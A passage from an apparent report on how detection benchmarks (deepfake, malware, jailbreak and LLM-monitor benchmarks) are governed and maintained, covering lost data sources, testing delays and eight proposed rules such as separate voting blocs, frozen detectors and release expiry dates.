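A consortium can combine resources that no single member has. WITNESS brings MNW real cases that fact-checkers could not settle, which Microsoft and Northwestern University could not have generated. Having several partners also gives the benchmark some protection if one loses interest. Conflicts of interest remain, since Microsoft has a stake in how people judge AI-generated media. MNW would be easier to trust if the partners said who makes the final decision on which generators to include and what happens when they disagree.

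ASVspoof, the series of contests in detecting fake speech, has a wider circle of contributors, but its organisers kept control of the data, the tasks and the scoring. When they changed the main measure for the fifth edition, vendors with a lead under the old one could not vote to block the change. But coordinating so many volunteers is slow, as the three-year wait for that edition suggests.

Research groups can be the most open benchmark operators. LAMDA, for example, includes figures that reveal weaknesses in its own labels. But somebody has to turn such findings into a corrected release each year, and universities reward researchers much more for creating a new dataset than for repeatedly correcting an old one. Maintenance may also stop when a grant ends or the student who understands the code graduates.

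BELLS, the proposed benchmark for tools that monitor language models, has the same problem at an earlier stage. The design depends on someone finding funding and staff to go beyond the initial dataset, and that work may never lead to another paper.

### How upkeep fails

The source of samples is often the first thing to disappear. JailbreakChat, the website that supplied most of the jailbreaks in JailbreaksOverTime, is no longer maintained. Extending the dataset to 2026 would require a different source, and a change in detectors' scores could then be due to the new source rather than new attacks.

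Deepfake-Eval-2024 also lost a source of new samples when TrueMedia.org, the non-profit whose detection service supplied part of the dataset, closed that service in January 2025. TrueMedia.org made its software public, so others can run the code, but they can't easily recreate a service that journalists and voters know and send media to. A benchmark can therefore be left without a way to continue even if the project behind it meets all its goals.

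VirusTotal is a bigger dependency, because EMBER2024 relies on it for files, dates and labels, and LAMDA relies on it for labels. The company could, for ordinary business reasons, raise its prices, restrict academic access or change which antivirus engines it runs, and researchers would have no say.

The risk grows with each outside service a benchmark needs. Suppose it needs three, and each has a 5% chance per year of closing or becoming unusable. If these events are independent, the chance that all three last six years, the gap between EMBER's second and third editions, is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. With one service it would be 74%. The 5% is only an assumption, but a benchmark that looks secure this year may still not survive until its next edition.

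Testing organizations with money and staff can also run late. AMTSO (2026) mentioned a backlog of overdue tests in its newsletter of 17 July. Artifact Security announced its scam and phishing test in December 2025 and published the results more than seven months later. Scam pages are often short-lived, so the attacks in such a test may be long gone by the time buyers read the report.

### Minimum rules

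These cases suggest eight rules for a living benchmark. Some address failures that have already happened, and others address weaknesses that critics have identified.

| Rule | Failure or weakness behind it |
|---|---|
| Name an owner and a successor for each of the six decisions | TrueMedia.org closed, and nobody took over its collecting |
| Count the votes of vendors, testers and users separately | Vendors can outvote testers in AMTSO |
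| Freeze detectors before drawing the test samples | NSS Labs feared that vendors would prepare for announced tests |
| Let every tested developer dispute labels free of charge | AMTSO's standard lets labs limit disputes to paying clients |
| Publish the scoring rules even if the samples are secret | The UK framework sets a standard that companies can't read |
| Log changes to the data as well as to the results | NIST's log does not identify versions of its photographs |
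| Keep dated copies of outside data, and use a second source | JailbreakChat went out of use, and malware benchmarks rely on VirusTotal |
| Give every release an expiry date | Researchers still use EMBER's 2018 files |

Separate votes prevent the larger group from changing the rules alone. If a body has 45 vendors and 15 testers, and a new rule needs 70% of the votes, the vendors can pass it without any testers because 70% is only 42 votes. If the rule instead needs a majority in each group, at least eight testers must agree. But vendors pay many of the testers, so the two groups might still agree on a rule that makes every product look good. Buyers and academic researchers should therefore form a third group with the same power to block a change.

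Freezing the detectors would largely settle the argument over advance notice. Developers could read the full method months ahead, but each would submit a final version before the maintainers drew the first test sample. Products that depend on constant updates would need a second test with updates switched on, and the maintainers would report the two results separately so that readers could see how much a product gains from its updates.

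A second data source is worth adding before the first one fails. If maintainers collect from both for at least one release, they can measure how much detectors' scores differ between the two. If the first source then fails, they can continue with the second without mistaking the switch for a change in attacks. They also need permission to keep their copies of the data, which is easier to negotiate while the source is still running.

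How soon a release expires should depend on how fast the attacks change, for example a year for Windows malware and three months for jailbreaks. After that, the release stays available for comparisons over time, but its maintainers stop accepting scores on it as evidence of a detector's current performance. They should also set aside enough money at the start for a closing release that includes a final label check, working copies of the feature code and anchor detectors, and a leaderboard notice that no more data will follow.
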